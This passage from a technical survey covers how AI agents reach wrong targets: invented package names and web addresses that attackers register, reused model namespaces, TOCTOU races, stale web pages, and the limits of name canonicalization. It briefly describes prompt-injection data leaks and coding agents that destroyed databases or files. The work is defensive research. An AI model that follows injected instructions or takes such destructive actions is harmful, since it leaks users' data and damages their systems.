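The simplest defence is to look up each name in the registry before installing it, but Spracklen and colleagues point out that this fails once an attacker has registered the name. In *Names Can Hurt* (2026), a classifier flagged 179 package names as invented or dubious. The names came from coding models that people run on their own computers, and half of them were already on PyPI. The paper describes the registered ones as squats or low-quality lookalikes, but its list also includes a Mozilla project, so a package can look suspicious and still be genuine.

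*PackMonitor* (2026) proposes monitoring package names as the model writes them, so that the model can't complete a name that doesn't exist. This prevents invented names, but it doesn't block an attacker's package, because that package exists.

The date a package was first registered is more informative. *Importing Phantoms* (2025) counts a package as invented if it first appeared after the model's training data ended, because the model couldn't have learned about it. An installer could ask the user about any package registered after that date. That would catch names that attackers register after a new model invents them. It would also ask needlessly about new packages that the agent found in current documentation, and it would miss malicious packages registered before the training data ended.

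Registries can protect everyone by blocking the registration of a name. Churilov sent an earlier version of his list to PyPI and to Socket, a company that monitors packages for malware. Socket found that outsiders could register 12 of the 18 npm names. PyPI reported that its rules left 41 of the more than 100 Python names available. Blocking takes constant work because each new model may invent different names.

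Once a project has the right package, a lockfile can help keep it. A lockfile lists the exact version of every package in a project, usually with a content hash for each. A content hash is a short string calculated from all the bytes in a file. Changing a single byte gives a different hash, and modern hash functions are designed to make it infeasible to find another file with the same one. When the project is installed again, the installer recalculates the hash of each download and stops if it doesn't match the one in the lockfile.

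A lockfile that records each package's hash protects against a package that changes under the same name. It doesn't help with the first installation, when the installer records the hash of whatever it has just downloaded. If the agent chose an attacker's package, the lockfile ensures that everyone else on the project gets it too. A team can therefore let an agent install anything already in the lockfile but require a person's approval before the agent adds a new package.

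### Web addresses that models make up

Models also invent web addresses. In 2025 Netcraft asked models from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family where to log in to 50 brands' websites. The answers contained 97 different domains. The brands owned 64 of these, 28 were unregistered or had no active site, and 5 belonged to unrelated businesses.

Netcraft, which sells protection against fake sites, gave a wrong domain that appeared once in the model's answers the same weight as a correct one that may have appeared a hundred times. Its count therefore doesn't support its conclusion that more than one in three users could end up at a site the brand doesn't own.

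*Phantom Squatting*, published in June 2026 by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports a much larger test. Two small models from 2025 answered 685,339 prompts about 913 brands and produced 2.1 million addresses, about 37% of which didn't exist. The researchers designed the prompts to exploit known weaknesses, such as a model's tendency to accept a false premise.

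Most of the nonexistent addresses weren't available to an attacker. In half of them, the model had added a made-up path to a real domain, and in another 39.5% it had made up a subdomain. Only the domain's owner can create either. In the remaining 10.8%, nobody had registered the domain. That is fewer than 88,000 addresses, which doesn't fit Unit 42's claim that it found about 250,000 unregistered domains.

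Attackers later used some of the invented domains. On 8 March 2026, the models produced addresses on an unregistered domain that resembled a postal service's online marketplace. Someone registered it 23 days later and set up a fake shop to steal payment details. Another domain was registered 51 days after the models produced it, and the site offered a malicious Android app.

Unit 42 argues that the fake shop's creator got the name from a model's predictions, but the evidence shows only that an AI assistant helped to build the site. People can guess such names too. In one case, an attacker had registered a fake bank domain 11 months before Unit 42's models generated it. The risk is the same either way, because an agent could send data to whoever owns the domain.

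Invented addresses are less common when models can search the web. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) checked addresses that models and research agents cited as sources. It classed a dead address as invented if the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy of it, though the archive may have missed some real pages. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied 171,264 conversations donated by users of four chatbots and ran newer models on 1,000 of the users' prompts.

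| Study | What the models did | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 42 | Answered prompts designed to cause errors | Different addresses | 37% didn't exist |
| Netcraft | Gave login addresses for 50 brands | Different domains | 34% not the brand's |
| Rao and colleagues | Answered research questions, mostly with search | Cited addresses | 3–13% invented |
| Amani and colleagues | Answered ordinary requests with search | Cited addresses | 1–2% invented |

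In the donated conversations, about 95% or more of the cited addresses on each platform came straight from search results. A model that copies an address doesn't have to recall or construct one, although a search can return a fake page, as in the Wells Fargo case.

### Does the address work, and who owns it?

Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that tests whether a web address works and looks for an archived copy. The share of dead addresses in GPT-5.1's answers fell from 16.0% to 0.6%, and the other two models also ended up below 1%. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, called the tool but kept proposing addresses the tool had flagged, and 7.5% of its final addresses were dead.

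Testing whether an address loads works well for citations but could give false confidence about a login page, because a fake page also loads. The test also has to contact the address, so it can send any private data in the address to a stranger.

Registration records are a better guide to ownership. *Can LLMs Reason About Brand Ownership?* (Mashood and Nabeel, 2026) tested whether four models could tell if particular domains belonged to particular brands. From memory, the models nearly always answered no, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised 11% of the brands' own domains. Web search alone didn't help, but with both search and a tool for looking up registrations, Claude recognised 80% and wrongly accepted one of 1,795 other domains.

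The test favoured the lookup tool because the researchers had used registration records to decide many of the correct answers. Some owners also use a privacy service to hide their details. An agent that handles payments or passwords should preferably start from an address the user has saved and use registration records only when there isn't one.

### Opening only addresses that are already public

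OpenAI restricts the web addresses that its agents open automatically. A separate program, which has no access to users' conversations, scans the public web and records the addresses it finds. An agent can open an address automatically only if that exact address is in the record. Otherwise, the system tells the agent to try another site or warns the user before opening the address.

OpenAI built this mechanism to stop data leaks. An attacker can trick an agent into requesting an address that contains private information, then read that information in the server's logs. An address that was already public is unlikely to contain anything from the user's conversation. According to OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection*, the same mechanism covers page visits in OpenAI's Atlas browser and in its Deep Research agent.

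The rule should also catch most addresses that a model has just invented, because they won't be in the record. It doesn't catch a fake login page that the scanner has already recorded, and OpenAI says the rule doesn't show that a page is trustworthy. The rule can also interrupt legitimate work. OpenAI's *ChatGPT generated links* explains that some sites ask the company not to catalogue them, so ChatGPT asks for confirmation of every link to those sites.

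### Names that pass to a new owner

A saved name can lead to the wrong place by the time an agent uses it months later. Domain registrations expire, for example, and if the owner doesn't renew, someone else can register the domain. Old links and saved addresses then lead to the new owner's server.

The same can happen with AI models. Hugging Face identifies each model by its author's account name and the model's own name. Unit 42's *Model Namespace Reuse* describes how software that downloads a model by this identifier can get the wrong one after the author has deleted or transferred the original. If the author has deleted the account, someone else can register the account name and upload a different model under the same identifier.

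A model's transfer to another account is harder to notice, because Hugging Face redirects the old name to the new location. According to SC Media, if the old account is deleted, someone else can register its name and reuse the old model name to replace the original, as with GitHub's redirects. The software then downloads the replacement without any interruption that would alert its users.

The researchers found abandoned names in the model catalogues of Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. They registered some of them and uploaded models containing their own code. SecurityWeek reports that when Vertex AI ran one of these models, the researchers gained access to the environment that hosted it. Vertex AI had listed the original model as verified, and the label stayed with the name after the owner changed.

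Content hashes, which are identifiers calculated from contents, work well here. Hugging Face gives one to every saved version of a model repository. If software requests a particular version by its hash, a new owner's model won't match and the download fails. The developer then has to find out where the model went. Keeping a private copy avoids the failed download. Requesting a fixed version also means that the developer has to choose new versions by hand to get improvements.

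A hash is little use for most web pages, because their contents change for good reasons. An agent can instead compare the domain's registration date with the date the user saved the address. If the registration is newer, the earlier registration must have lapsed and someone has registered the name again. If the owner sold the domain without letting it lapse, the registration date normally stays the same, so this check misses the change of owner.

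## What if the target changes between the check and the action?

A target can change over months, as when a domain changes hands, or in the few seconds between an agent's check and its action. For example, a colleague might replace the launch notes with another file just after the agent has confirmed that the notes are this year's.

The time between checking and acting is the check-use gap. Security researchers call the weakness this gap creates time-of-check to time-of-use, or TOCTOU. In *Portably Solving File TOCTTOU Races with Hardness Amplification*, Tsafrir, Hertz and colleagues trace the idea to a description from 1974, so programmers had dealt with it for decades before agents existed.

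### The symlink race

In the classic case, a program with high privileges works for a user with low ones. Suppose a program that runs as administrator saves a log to whatever file the user names. It should write only where the user could, so it first checks whether the user may write to that path. The check passes, but before the program opens the path, someone replaces the file with a symbolic link to a protected one. The program follows the link and writes to the protected file with administrator privileges.

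Here the link doesn't exist until the check is over, whereas with the link flaws in coding tools, it was usually in place when the check ran and a better check would have found it.

Bishop and Dilger (1996), in *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses*, called this a binding flaw because the program wrongly assumes that a name stays attached to one object. They said an attack is possible only if the program leaves an interval between one step and a later step that relies on it, and an untrusted person can change what the name refers to during that interval. If only trusted people can alter the directories along the path, an outsider can't exploit the interval.

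Whether the interval is dangerous also depends on how the program refers to the file. The operating system looks up a path again each time a program uses it. But when a program opens a file, the system gives it a file descriptor, which refers to the file itself. If the program makes both its check and its change through the descriptor, pointing the path at a different file in between has no effect.

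A coding agent often meets both conditions. It refers to files by path, and it runs project scripts, installers and tests that can change the workspace while the agent is thinking. In the Claude Code flaw involving two processes, for example, a sandboxed command could create a link that redirected a later write.

### Why repeated checks failed

Dean and Hu (2004) proved in *Fixing Races for Fun and Profit* that checking the path several times can't reliably protect a program if it can check permissions only by name and an attacker can time every change perfectly. The attacker puts a permitted file in place before each check and a forbidden one in place before each opening. Every check finds the permitted file and every opening returns the same forbidden file, so the program detects no inconsistency.

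Dean and Hu hoped to exploit real attackers' imperfect timing. In their tests, the classic attack succeeded 14 times in a million attempts on one fairly modern computer, compared with 1,316 times on a machine from the early 1990s. They proposed repeating the check and the opening *k* more times and confirming that each opening reached the same file. An attacker would then have to win 2*k* + 1 races in a row. If the chance of winning one race is *p*, the chance of winning them all is about *p*^(2*k* + 1). With seven repeats and a one-in-ten chance per race, the attacker's chance of success would be one in 10^15.

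The calculation fails if the attacker can make *p* close to 1, as Borisov, Johnson and colleagues (2005) did in a reply. They beat the defence at its recommended setting in 92 of 100 trials on FreeBSD, 98 on Linux and all 100 on Solaris. According to Tsafrir and colleagues, Hu later wrote that Borisov's team had "beautifully and thoroughly demolished" the scheme. Tsafrir's team designed a stronger version in 2008, but Cai, Gui and Johnson (2009) broke that too and concluded that programmers should use methods proven secure. For files, this generally means continuing to use the file already opened instead of looking up its name again.

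### How an agent widens the gap

In an ordinary program, the gap between the check and the action usually lasts milliseconds, so people long considered these races hard to exploit. An agent's gap often includes a whole run of a language model. In *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, Xu (2026) timed an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 on ten desktop tasks. The time between the screenshot and the resulting click averaged 6.51 seconds, ranging from 3.18 to 13.23 seconds. Xu also cites a study of Android phones that found gaps of 4.18 to 15.43 seconds.

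The gap between the check and the action would shrink with faster models and grow with longer reasoning. If the agent waits for a person's approval, the gap lasts until the person answers, which could take hours.

Dean and Hu expected faster processors to make races rarer, because a program would get more done before another could interrupt it. Agents reverse that trend because they leave more time between the check and the action. An attacker no longer has to change the target within milliseconds, and changing a page a few seconds after it loads may be enough. There is also more time for ordinary events, such as a colleague's edit or an advertisement that loads late, to change the target.

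### Office tasks that read first and act later

Lilienthal and Hong looked for such gaps in everyday tasks. They started with 97 tasks from AgentDojo, a test suite with simulated banking, Slack, travel and office accounts. They removed tasks about planted instructions and tasks with fewer than two tool calls, and named the remaining 66 TOCTOU-Bench.

For each task, they examined the correct sequence of tool calls by hand. They labelled a task vulnerable if an early call read something, a later call depended on it staying the same, and it could change in between. By this standard, 56 of the 66 tasks were vulnerable.

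These labels mark possible races. Nobody attacked the agent or changed the accounts while it worked, so the count doesn't show how many tasks an outsider could have exploited. Lilienthal and Hong looked for the interval that Bishop and Dilger described, but mostly didn't examine who could change the target during it. Almost anyone can add a message to a user's inbox, for example, but few people can change the user's calendar entries.

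Lilienthal and Hong tried three defences. In one, a model rewrote the user's request to encourage the agent to act in a single step or to check again immediately before acting. The number of vulnerable plans fell only from 55 to 53, though the rewriting didn't make any safe plan vulnerable. They suggest the effect was small because the requests were already too explicit to leave much room for a different plan.

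Another defence was an automatic monitor that used GPT-4o to flag, from the descriptions of all the tools, ordered pairs in which the later tool might rely on something the earlier one had read. The monitor was designed to stop the agent and alert the user when such a pair came up. It caught 25% of the vulnerable cases among the reference sequences and 14% among the agent's own plans. On a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means separating vulnerable from safe sequences perfectly, it scored 0.62 on the reference sequences and 0.57 on the agent's plans.

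Tool descriptions alone don't give a monitor enough information for this job. Reading a calendar and then sending an email is risky if the email says when a meeting takes place, but harmless if it's about something else. The monitor would also need to know what the user asked for.

### Joining the check to the action

The remaining defence joins two tools into one, which cut the average gap from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds in the simulated Slack workspace. Lilienthal and Hong call the joined tool atomic, meaning that nothing can happen between its parts. But they still measured a gap, so another program could in principle make a change during it. The gap closes completely only if the service that holds the data tests the condition and makes the change in one operation.

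Joining tools works only if the agent has nothing to decide between the lookup and the action. An agent can look up Alex's account and send a finished message in one step, but it can't read and correct the launch notes that way, because the corrections depend on what the notes contain.

A tool that joins the lookup and the action also removes a chance for the model to notice a mistake. If the lookup finds two people called Alex, a model that reads the result can ask which one the user meant, but a joined tool may message whichever comes first. The tool therefore needs its own rule to stop when there's more than one match.

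With all three defences in use, the share of executed runs that contained a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. In a set of 66 tasks, that is a drop from about eight runs to five, which is weak evidence that the defences work.

The 12% figure is also hard to reconcile with 55 vulnerable plans out of 66. It may include only runs the automatic monitor flagged, since 12% of 66 and 14% of 55 are both about eight. If so, the monitor would have missed most of the vulnerable runs both before and after the defences, and the drop would be weak evidence of how many remained.

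### Web pages that change while the agent thinks

Jiang and colleagues studied a shorter sequence, in which an agent looks at a web page, chooses one action and carries it out. They write *s_c* for the state of the page at the check and *s_u* for its state when the agent acts. With Bind(*a*, *s*) again standing for what action *a* refers to in state *s*, the action is vulnerable when both of these hold:

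*s_c* ≠ *s_u*, and Bind(*a*, *s_c*) ≠ Bind(*a*, *s_u*).

A new advertisement at the bottom of a page meets only the first part of the definition, because clicking "Buy" still presses the same button. The definition also covers values. If an agent decides to buy a ticket because it costs $500, the decision depends on the price as well as the button.

Researchers tested ten open-source agents on nine constructed pages, which changed on a fixed schedule, and on five real websites. Their benchmark, DynWeb, includes three kinds of change.

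| What changes | Example | Cases | Agents that failed every case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | A subscription pop-up covers the link to an article | 5 | 7 of 10 |
| Values | A ticket rises from $500 to $700, above the user's $600 limit | 7 | 10 of 10 |
| Expiry | A one-time login code runs out before the agent submits it | 2 | 10 of 10 |

The other three agents, Agent-E, WebVoyager and Browser-Use, passed all five layout cases because they select an element in the page's underlying structure, such as a particular link. If the link moves, the action still applies to it, and if the link disappears, the action usually fails with an error, which is much safer than clicking on something else. Most of the agents instead choose a position on the screen, such as a point 300 pixels from the left and 200 from the top. Anything that covers that point receives the click, as the advertisement that loaded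 late on the *Forbes* page did.

How an agent acts on a page matters more than what it sees. The agent Midscene reads the page's structure but clicks by position, and it failed every layout case. WebVoyager and Browser-Use work with both screenshots and structure, and they passed because they act on page elements.

Selecting an element doesn't help when a price changes, because the "Buy" button is still the same button and buys the same ticket. The agent has to read the price again just before buying, or the shop has to accept a price limit with the order and refuse the sale if the price is higher. A page can also change what a button does without replacing the button, so an agent on a hostile page can select the right button and still get the wrong result.

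The test shows that these agents act without looking again, but not how often pages change while an agent is planning. The constructed pages were timed to change then. The cases also vary in seriousness. An expired login code produces a refusal, which wastes time but doesn't send the action to a wrong target. In two of the real cases, the task was to find the current price of Apple shares or Bitcoin, and a slightly outdated answer counted as a failure, though few users would mind.

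The cases on the eBay and Amazon home pages are more convincing. Both sites rotate their promotions automatically, and seven agents opened a different promotion from the one they had chosen, with no attacker involved.

### Looking again just before acting

Jiang and colleagues also built a defence, which they tested on a sample agent published by OpenAI. It works in four steps.

1. When the agent observes the page, a program starts recording changes to the page's structure, text and layout.
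2. The model plans its next action while the recording continues.
3. Immediately before the action, the program looks at the record.
4. If the record is empty, the action goes ahead. If it contains any change, the program cancels the action and alerts the user.

Each of the 14 cases ran ten times and counted as a failure if any run went wrong. The agent failed every case without the defence and none with it. The defence added less than 0.05 seconds to each cycle. Warning the agent in its standing instructions to be careful about page updates made no difference, because it still acted on an old observation.

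However, all 14 cases included a change that ought to stop the agent, so an agent that refused to do anything would also have had no failures. The result therefore doesn't show how often the defence would interrupt useful work. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that advertisements and other changing content can trigger unnecessary alerts, but they didn't measure how many. The program ignores some cosmetic changes, such as a new background colour, but it could still stop the agent repeatedly on a busy news site.

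Part of the problem is that the defence reacts to almost any change on the page, while an action is by definition vulnerable only if the change affects what the action refers to. A narrower check could compare just the chosen button and the values that the decision depended on. It would interrupt less often, but someone would have to work out which values mattered, and the check would miss changes to any they overlooked. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) studies how precisely such guards block actions.

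Xu tested a different check that mainly compares a fresh screenshot with the earlier one. It raised no false alarms in 30 runs without an attacker, but a test desktop changes less than most web pages do. It also missed nearly every change that wasn't visible on screen. A program that monitors the page's structure may catch some of those changes, but it can't detect a window from another application that covers the browser. An agent that uses both a browser and a desktop may therefore need both checks.

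### The gap that remains

Even when the check comes just before the action, about 0.13 seconds pass between the last look at the record and the click, or about 1.3% of a ten-second planning time. Web browsers currently have no general way to freeze a page between the check and the click, so the target can still change.

Jiang and colleagues estimated the remaining risk by assuming that the planning time is equally likely to fall anywhere in a range of length *L*. If the remaining gap has length *w* and is shorter than *L*, an attacker who schedules one change has at most a *w*/*L* chance of landing in the gap. For a gap of 0.13 seconds and a planning time of 10 to 15 seconds, that limit is 0.13/5, or 2.6%. In practice, a change at a fixed time succeeded in 2 of 1,000 trials, and a change at a random time in 3 of 1,000.

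They consider such an attack impractical, partly because a web page can't observe how long the agent plans. They may be right, but Dean and Hu also relied on attackers getting the timing wrong, and their defence lasted only a year. A risk of 2 or 3 in 1,000 may be acceptable for opening a news article. For a payment, it would be better for the website or browser to reject the action if the conditions no longer hold. Jiang and colleagues propose a browser feature of this kind.

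### Stop, start again or adjust?

If the screen has changed, cancelling the action avoids an error but doesn't finish the task. *One Step, Four Clocks* (Chen and Wang, 2026) compares alternatives. In one task, the agent has to click a balloon that moves while the model is running. The agent can keep its original click, run the model again on a new screenshot, or let a small program update the position just before the click. The table gives success rates for the model Qwen3.8-27B, with 100 trials per entry.

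| What changes | Keep the action | Run the model again | Update the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balloon drifts at 2 pixels per second | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Balloon drifts at 4 pixels per second | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Balloon jumps once and then stays still | 0% | 99% | 100% |
| Login code changes once | 0% | 98% | 100% |

Running the model again made the agent miss a slowly drifting balloon that its original click would have hit, because the balloon moved out of reach during the extra model call. Rerunning the model worked only when the screen changed once and then stayed still. An update took about a thousandth of a second, while rerunning the model took up to 6.1 seconds.

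An update can't help when the decision has to change. In another task, a trading signal reverses while the agent is thinking, so the agent needs a different action. Chen and Wang's system runs the model again in such cases. The updates were also specific to each task, so somebody had to decide in advance what to track and which part of the action to replace.

That choice is easy with a balloon, because the program keeps track of which object it is following, but it's harder with the launch notes. If a colleague moves the notes to another folder, the agent should follow them there. If the colleague puts a template in their place, the old path leads to the wrong file, even if the agent looks it up again just before writing. The agent has to distinguish a file that has moved from a different file that has taken its name, and it can't do that from the path alone.

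### How much research there is

There is still little research on this problem in agents. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a survey from July 2026, covers 39 papers, only two of which address it. The survey acknowledges that its search wasn't exhaustive. It left out Xu's paper from April, for example, and Chen and Wang's didn't appear until November.

None of these experiments measures how often the problem occurs in everyday use. *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (2026) comes a little closer. It studies failures in software for agents that operate graphical interfaces, and attributes 26.3% of them to tools that gave the agent evidence that was nonexistent, outdated or unconnected to the current target. But this figure includes errors unrelated to timing, such as an agent trying to tap item 70 on a screen where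 its software had detected only 66.

The July survey also notes that the same weakness can affect the tools themselves. An agent may check a tool's description when it first connects and then trust the tool on every later call. The gap between the check and the use can last for weeks, and the tool's owner can change what the tool does during that time.

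## Can converting names to a standard form protect an agent?

Most of the repairs to the path flaws relied on canonicalization, in which a program converts the different ways of writing a name into one standard form before comparing names. This works well against aliases but helps little with lookalikes. By itself, it does not prevent an agent from choosing the wrong target or a target from changing later.

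### The ideal and how it fails

Thaler (2013), in *Issues in Identifier Comparison for Security Purposes*, describes the usual procedure. A program converts both names to standard form and tests whether the results are identical. Write *T*(*a*) for the target that name *a* leads to and *C*(*a*) for its standard form. An ideal conversion would satisfy this rule for any two names:

*C*(*a*) = *C*(*b*) exactly when *T*(*a*) = *T*(*b*).

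A conversion can break the rule by giving the same form to two names that lead to different targets (a false match) or different forms to two names that lead to the same target (a missed match).

The harm from a matching error depends on whether a match grants or denies access. On a list of approved folders, a false match lets the agent into a folder that isn't approved, while a missed match only causes an unnecessary refusal. On a list of forbidden files, the effects are reversed. According to Anthropic, Claude Code checks a request against its deny rules first, then against the rules that make it ask the user. If a deny rule misses an alias, the request moves on to rules that may be more lenient. OSV's *GHSA-66m2-gx93-v996* (2025) records such a miss involving symbolic links.

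A looser comparison usually misses fewer matches but produces more false ones. Thaler therefore advises designers who need both allow and deny rules to avoid names that have no agreed method of comparison.

Every system involved also has to use the same conversion. In an example of Thaler's, a company manages its employees' accounts at an outside service. The company's software treats "alice" and "alice#stuff" as two accounts, but the service ignores everything after the hash sign. The company gives "alice#stuff" to another employee, Chuck, and the service lets him into Alice's account. Either conversion might have been safe if both sides had used it.

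Even a shared conversion, if it uses only the text of a name, can't detect when the same name leads to different targets for different users or on different days. A conversion that also looks up the target can detect this, but the name may lead to a different target after the lookup.

### Two paths to one file

For file paths, the best standard form comes from looking the path up, because, as a lecture slide from UT Austin puts it, "A schema validates a string, not where the string resolves." A short function on the slide joins the requested path to the allowed folder, follows every link and refuses a result outside that folder. It returns a path rather than an open file, so the next program has to look the path up again, and by then someone may have added a link that leads elsewhere. The slide also includes the operating system's sandbox as a second barrier in case the check fails.

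A file can have more than one path even after a program follows every symbolic link, because it can also have hard links. A symbolic link contains another path, while a hard link is a second name for the same file. On Linux, each name leads to a numbered record called an i-node, which describes the file, and hard links to the same file lead to the same i-node. A hard link is therefore indistinguishable from the original file, according to *symlink* in the Linux Programmer's Manual, and nobody can tell afterwards which name came first, according to *link(2)* in Linux man-pages.

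Suppose "/work/app/notes.txt" and "/shared/notes.txt" are hard links to one file. Both paths are already in standard form, since neither contains a symbolic link to follow. A program that compares them finds two different paths, even though an edit through either one changes the same file.

Users of OpenClaw, an open-source agent, can restrict it to a workspace, though the restriction is off by default. According to GitLab's *GHSA-3jx4-q2m7-r496* (2026), versions before 2026.2.25 could, in some configurations, follow a hard link inside the workspace to a file that also had a name outside it. OpenClaw now rejects any file with more than one hard link, according to Vulners' *GHSA-3JX4-Q2M7-R496 OpenClaw* (2026), rather than trying to find the other name. This can also block harmless files, because some package managers use hard links to avoid storing the same code several times.

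Comparing i-node numbers would show that the two paths lead to one file, but not whether that file is inside the workspace. The workspace boundary applies to names, and this file has one name inside and one outside, so the developer has to decide what to do with such files.

Hard links are less flexible than symbolic links because they can't lead to a directory or to a file on another file system. Linux can also stop users from creating hard links to files they don't have permission to link.

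### Web addresses that lead to the same page

Berners-Lee (2005), in *URI Generic Syntax*, the standard also known as RFC 3986, considers the ideal rule and sets it aside. Two addresses ought to count as equivalent when they identify the same resource, but a program can't compare two resources unless it knows or controls both. It can only compare the addresses, with increasing effort:

1. It compares the text character by character.
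2. It applies rules that hold for all web addresses. For example, it puts the host into lowercase and removes unnecessary "." and ".." steps from the path.
3. It applies rules for the particular scheme. Under "http", the addresses "http://example.com" and "http://example.com:80/" are equivalent, because 80 is the default port and an empty path means "/".
4. It learns from the server's behaviour. If an address redirects to the same address with a slash added, a web crawler may treat the two as one from then on.

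Each step in converting addresses to a standard form finds more aliases, but no number of steps finds them all. Someone who owns two domains can serve the same launch notes from both, and an agent can't tell this from the text of the two addresses. Comparing addresses can therefore show that they are equivalent, but not that they lead to different things.

Berners-Lee accepts missed matches to avoid false ones. That suits a list of approved sites, but Thaler points out that it works poorly for a list of blocked sites, because a blocked page may have another address that the list doesn't include.

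A developer might instead look up both hosts and compare their network addresses. Thaler describes Java software that does this and explains why it is unreliable. Two unrelated organisations can share an address, which produces a false match. On a list of approved sites, a false match is more dangerous than a missed one. A host can also have several addresses, or a lookup can return different addresses in different places. Outsiders who can observe the lookups also learn something about the security decision.

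The order of the steps matters too. Web addresses can contain encoded characters, and decoding one may produce a slash or another character with a special meaning. Berners-Lee therefore requires programs to split an address into its parts before decoding them. Programs must also run security checks on the decoded text, because a check on the encoded text can approve a name that means something else after decoding.

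### Why "the launch notes" has no standard form

Thaler sorts names by how well a program can compare them. The program can compare "absolute" names byte by byte, and "definite" names by a single agreed rule, such as ignoring the case of English letters. "Indefinite" names, such as people's names, have no agreed rule. Email addresses are usually indefinite too, because each mail domain decides how to treat the part before the @ sign.

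A phrase like "the launch notes" is even harder to handle, because two colleagues can use exactly the same words for different documents, and one of them may use those words for a new document next year. Removing capitals and spaces doesn't help a program determine which document to open.

Thaler describes milder versions of both problems. "Localhost" means the user's own machine, so it refers to a different computer for each user. An address such as bob@example.com may belong to one Bob until he leaves the company, and then to another Bob hired later. A program can add the missing context to such a name, for example by turning "alice" into "alice@example.com". The context for the launch notes includes the conversation, the user's current project and perhaps something they said last week, and no rule specifies which of these to add.

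An organisation can decide in advance what some names refer to. *Faramesh* (2026) describes a checkpoint between agents and their tools that converts each proposed action to a standard form before evaluating it. Two refund requests with the same details in a different order automatically get the same form. Requests to deploy "billing" and "svc_billing" get the same form only if someone has supplied a fixed list of aliases that includes both. Such a list can be reliable for a company's services, which have few names that change slowly. A list for documents would need constant revision, and a person would still have to decide which document each name refers to.

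### What canonicalization does for each mismatch

The table applies this to the four ways of reaching a wrong target.

| Mismatch | What canonicalization does | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Two programs read a name differently, or a rule misses an alias | Removes the difference, if every program uses the same converted name | Hard links and web aliases that no rule reveals |
| Two names look alike | Lets a program compare them exactly, without accidental differences in encoding | A person or model can still choose the lookalike |
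| The agent chose the wrong thing | Nothing, because the wrong name can already be in standard form | The whole problem |
| The target changed after the check | Nothing by itself, because the standard form describes an earlier moment | The whole problem, unless the system checks again or keeps hold of the target |

A good conversion keeps lookalike names distinct because they lead to different targets. Any warning that two names look alike has to come from a separate table of confusable characters.

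The three accidents with coding agents show how much canonicalization can't prevent. At DataTalks.Club, the destroy command didn't name the database. The agent had replaced Terraform's state file with an older one, which changed the file's contents but would have left the standard form of its path the same.

Converting names to a standard form would not have prevented PocketOS's data loss. The agent used a volume ID that Railway had issued, and the ID had no other spelling to convert. It would have passed any check of its form, whether the agent picked the wrong volume or misunderstood how much one volume covered.

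Canonicalization might have helped with Gemini CLI, but only if it rejected paths that didn't exist. If Gupta's explanation is right, the agent moved files to a folder that didn't exist, and a strict lookup of the destination would have failed and stopped it. But a tool that lets agents create files has to accept a path whose last part is missing, and a lookup with that exception would have approved the same move. The tool needed to check that the destination was an existing folder, which is separate from converting its path to a standard form.

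### Converting a value and choosing a thing

Researchers who test agents often use "canonicalization" more broadly, for every step in turning a user's phrase into a value a tool accepts. An influential early example is *ToolSandbox* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2024), a test suite from Apple with 1,032 scenarios and 34 tools for tasks such as sending messages, setting reminders and looking up places. A model plays the user, and the score measures how closely the agent's run matches key events the test's designers specified.

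The designers' examples of canonicalization range from simple rewriting to choosing between possible meanings. An agent can turn "1B" into 1,000,000,000 by a rule. It can turn "this Friday" into a date if it knows today's date and what the speaker means by "this". It can turn "Golden Gate Bridge" into coordinates by looking up a famous place. Even "$", which the designers convert to US dollars, is ambiguous for a user in Canada.

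On the scenarios that required canonicalization, GPT-4o scored highest of 13 models, with 76.6 out of 100, and the best open model scored 19.9. GPT-4o scored 87.8 on scenarios that needed only one tool call. These models are old, and because the categories overlap, a low score could also reflect trouble with several tools or a missing detail. The errors Lu and colleagues describe are more useful than the scores. Models often invented timestamps or got relative dates wrong. In one case, a search returned several places and the model took the first without asking the user.

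Lu and colleagues count both as canonicalization errors, but the two errors need different remedies. A calendar program can fix the date, since there is one right answer once the starting date and the speaker's convention are known. To choose the right place, the agent needs more information about what the user wants, which more careful conversion can't supply. The entity gate therefore compares candidates and asks the user when two are close.

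Newer work suggests that agents still have trouble with exact values. *TRACE* (2026), which proposes a way to train agents in skills they lack, describes a ToolSandbox test in which a model was asked on 26 March to set a reminder for "tomorrow 5PM". The model had a tool for converting timestamps to dates, but it guessed the date instead and set the reminder for 25 March, which had already passed.

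Wrong values are also the largest group of failures in *From Text to Voice* (2026), a test of agents that take spoken requests. They make up 54.3% of the failures with GPT-Realtime-1.5 and 57.2% with Gemini-3.1-Flash-Live, including cases where the model misheard a word. *Agent Seer* (2026), whose software writes test scenarios from descriptions of tools, finds a similar pattern in generated tool calls. The names and types of the inputs were mostly right, but of 360 records with faulty inputs, 223 failed mainly because a value was inaccurate. None of these figures separates badly converted values from wrongly chosen people or files, so we can't tell from them how much a better converter would help.

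An agent sometimes loses the context it needs for a conversion before making it. *From Retrieval to Reconstruction* (2026) describes a memory system for long conversations. In a conversation dated 8 May 2023, a speaker referred to a painting from "last year". The system saved the date of the conversation but didn't work out that "last year" meant 2022, so when a question later asked for the date of the painting, it answered 8 May 2023. Such failures made up 44% of the errors on questions about time in the sample the researchers analysed. An agent that saves notes should convert such phrases while it still has the date, and keep the original words in case the conversion was wrong.

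Benchmark designers don't agree on the right form either. According to *UniToolCall* (2026), ACEBench requires an agent to turn "tomorrow" into an exact time, while HammerBench requires it to keep the word unchanged. Either can be correct, depending on what the tool accepts, so an agent that always handles such words the same way can do well on one benchmark and badly on the other.

*UniToolCall* also shows why a standard form that suits one purpose can be wrong for another. Before scoring a tool call, it removes punctuation and digits from the tool's name and lowercases the letters, so "uber.ride" and "uber_ride" match. Two tools whose names differ only by a version number would also match. That might slightly distort a score, but in a permission check it could let an agent use a tool that nobody had approved.

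### What should a person see before approving an action?

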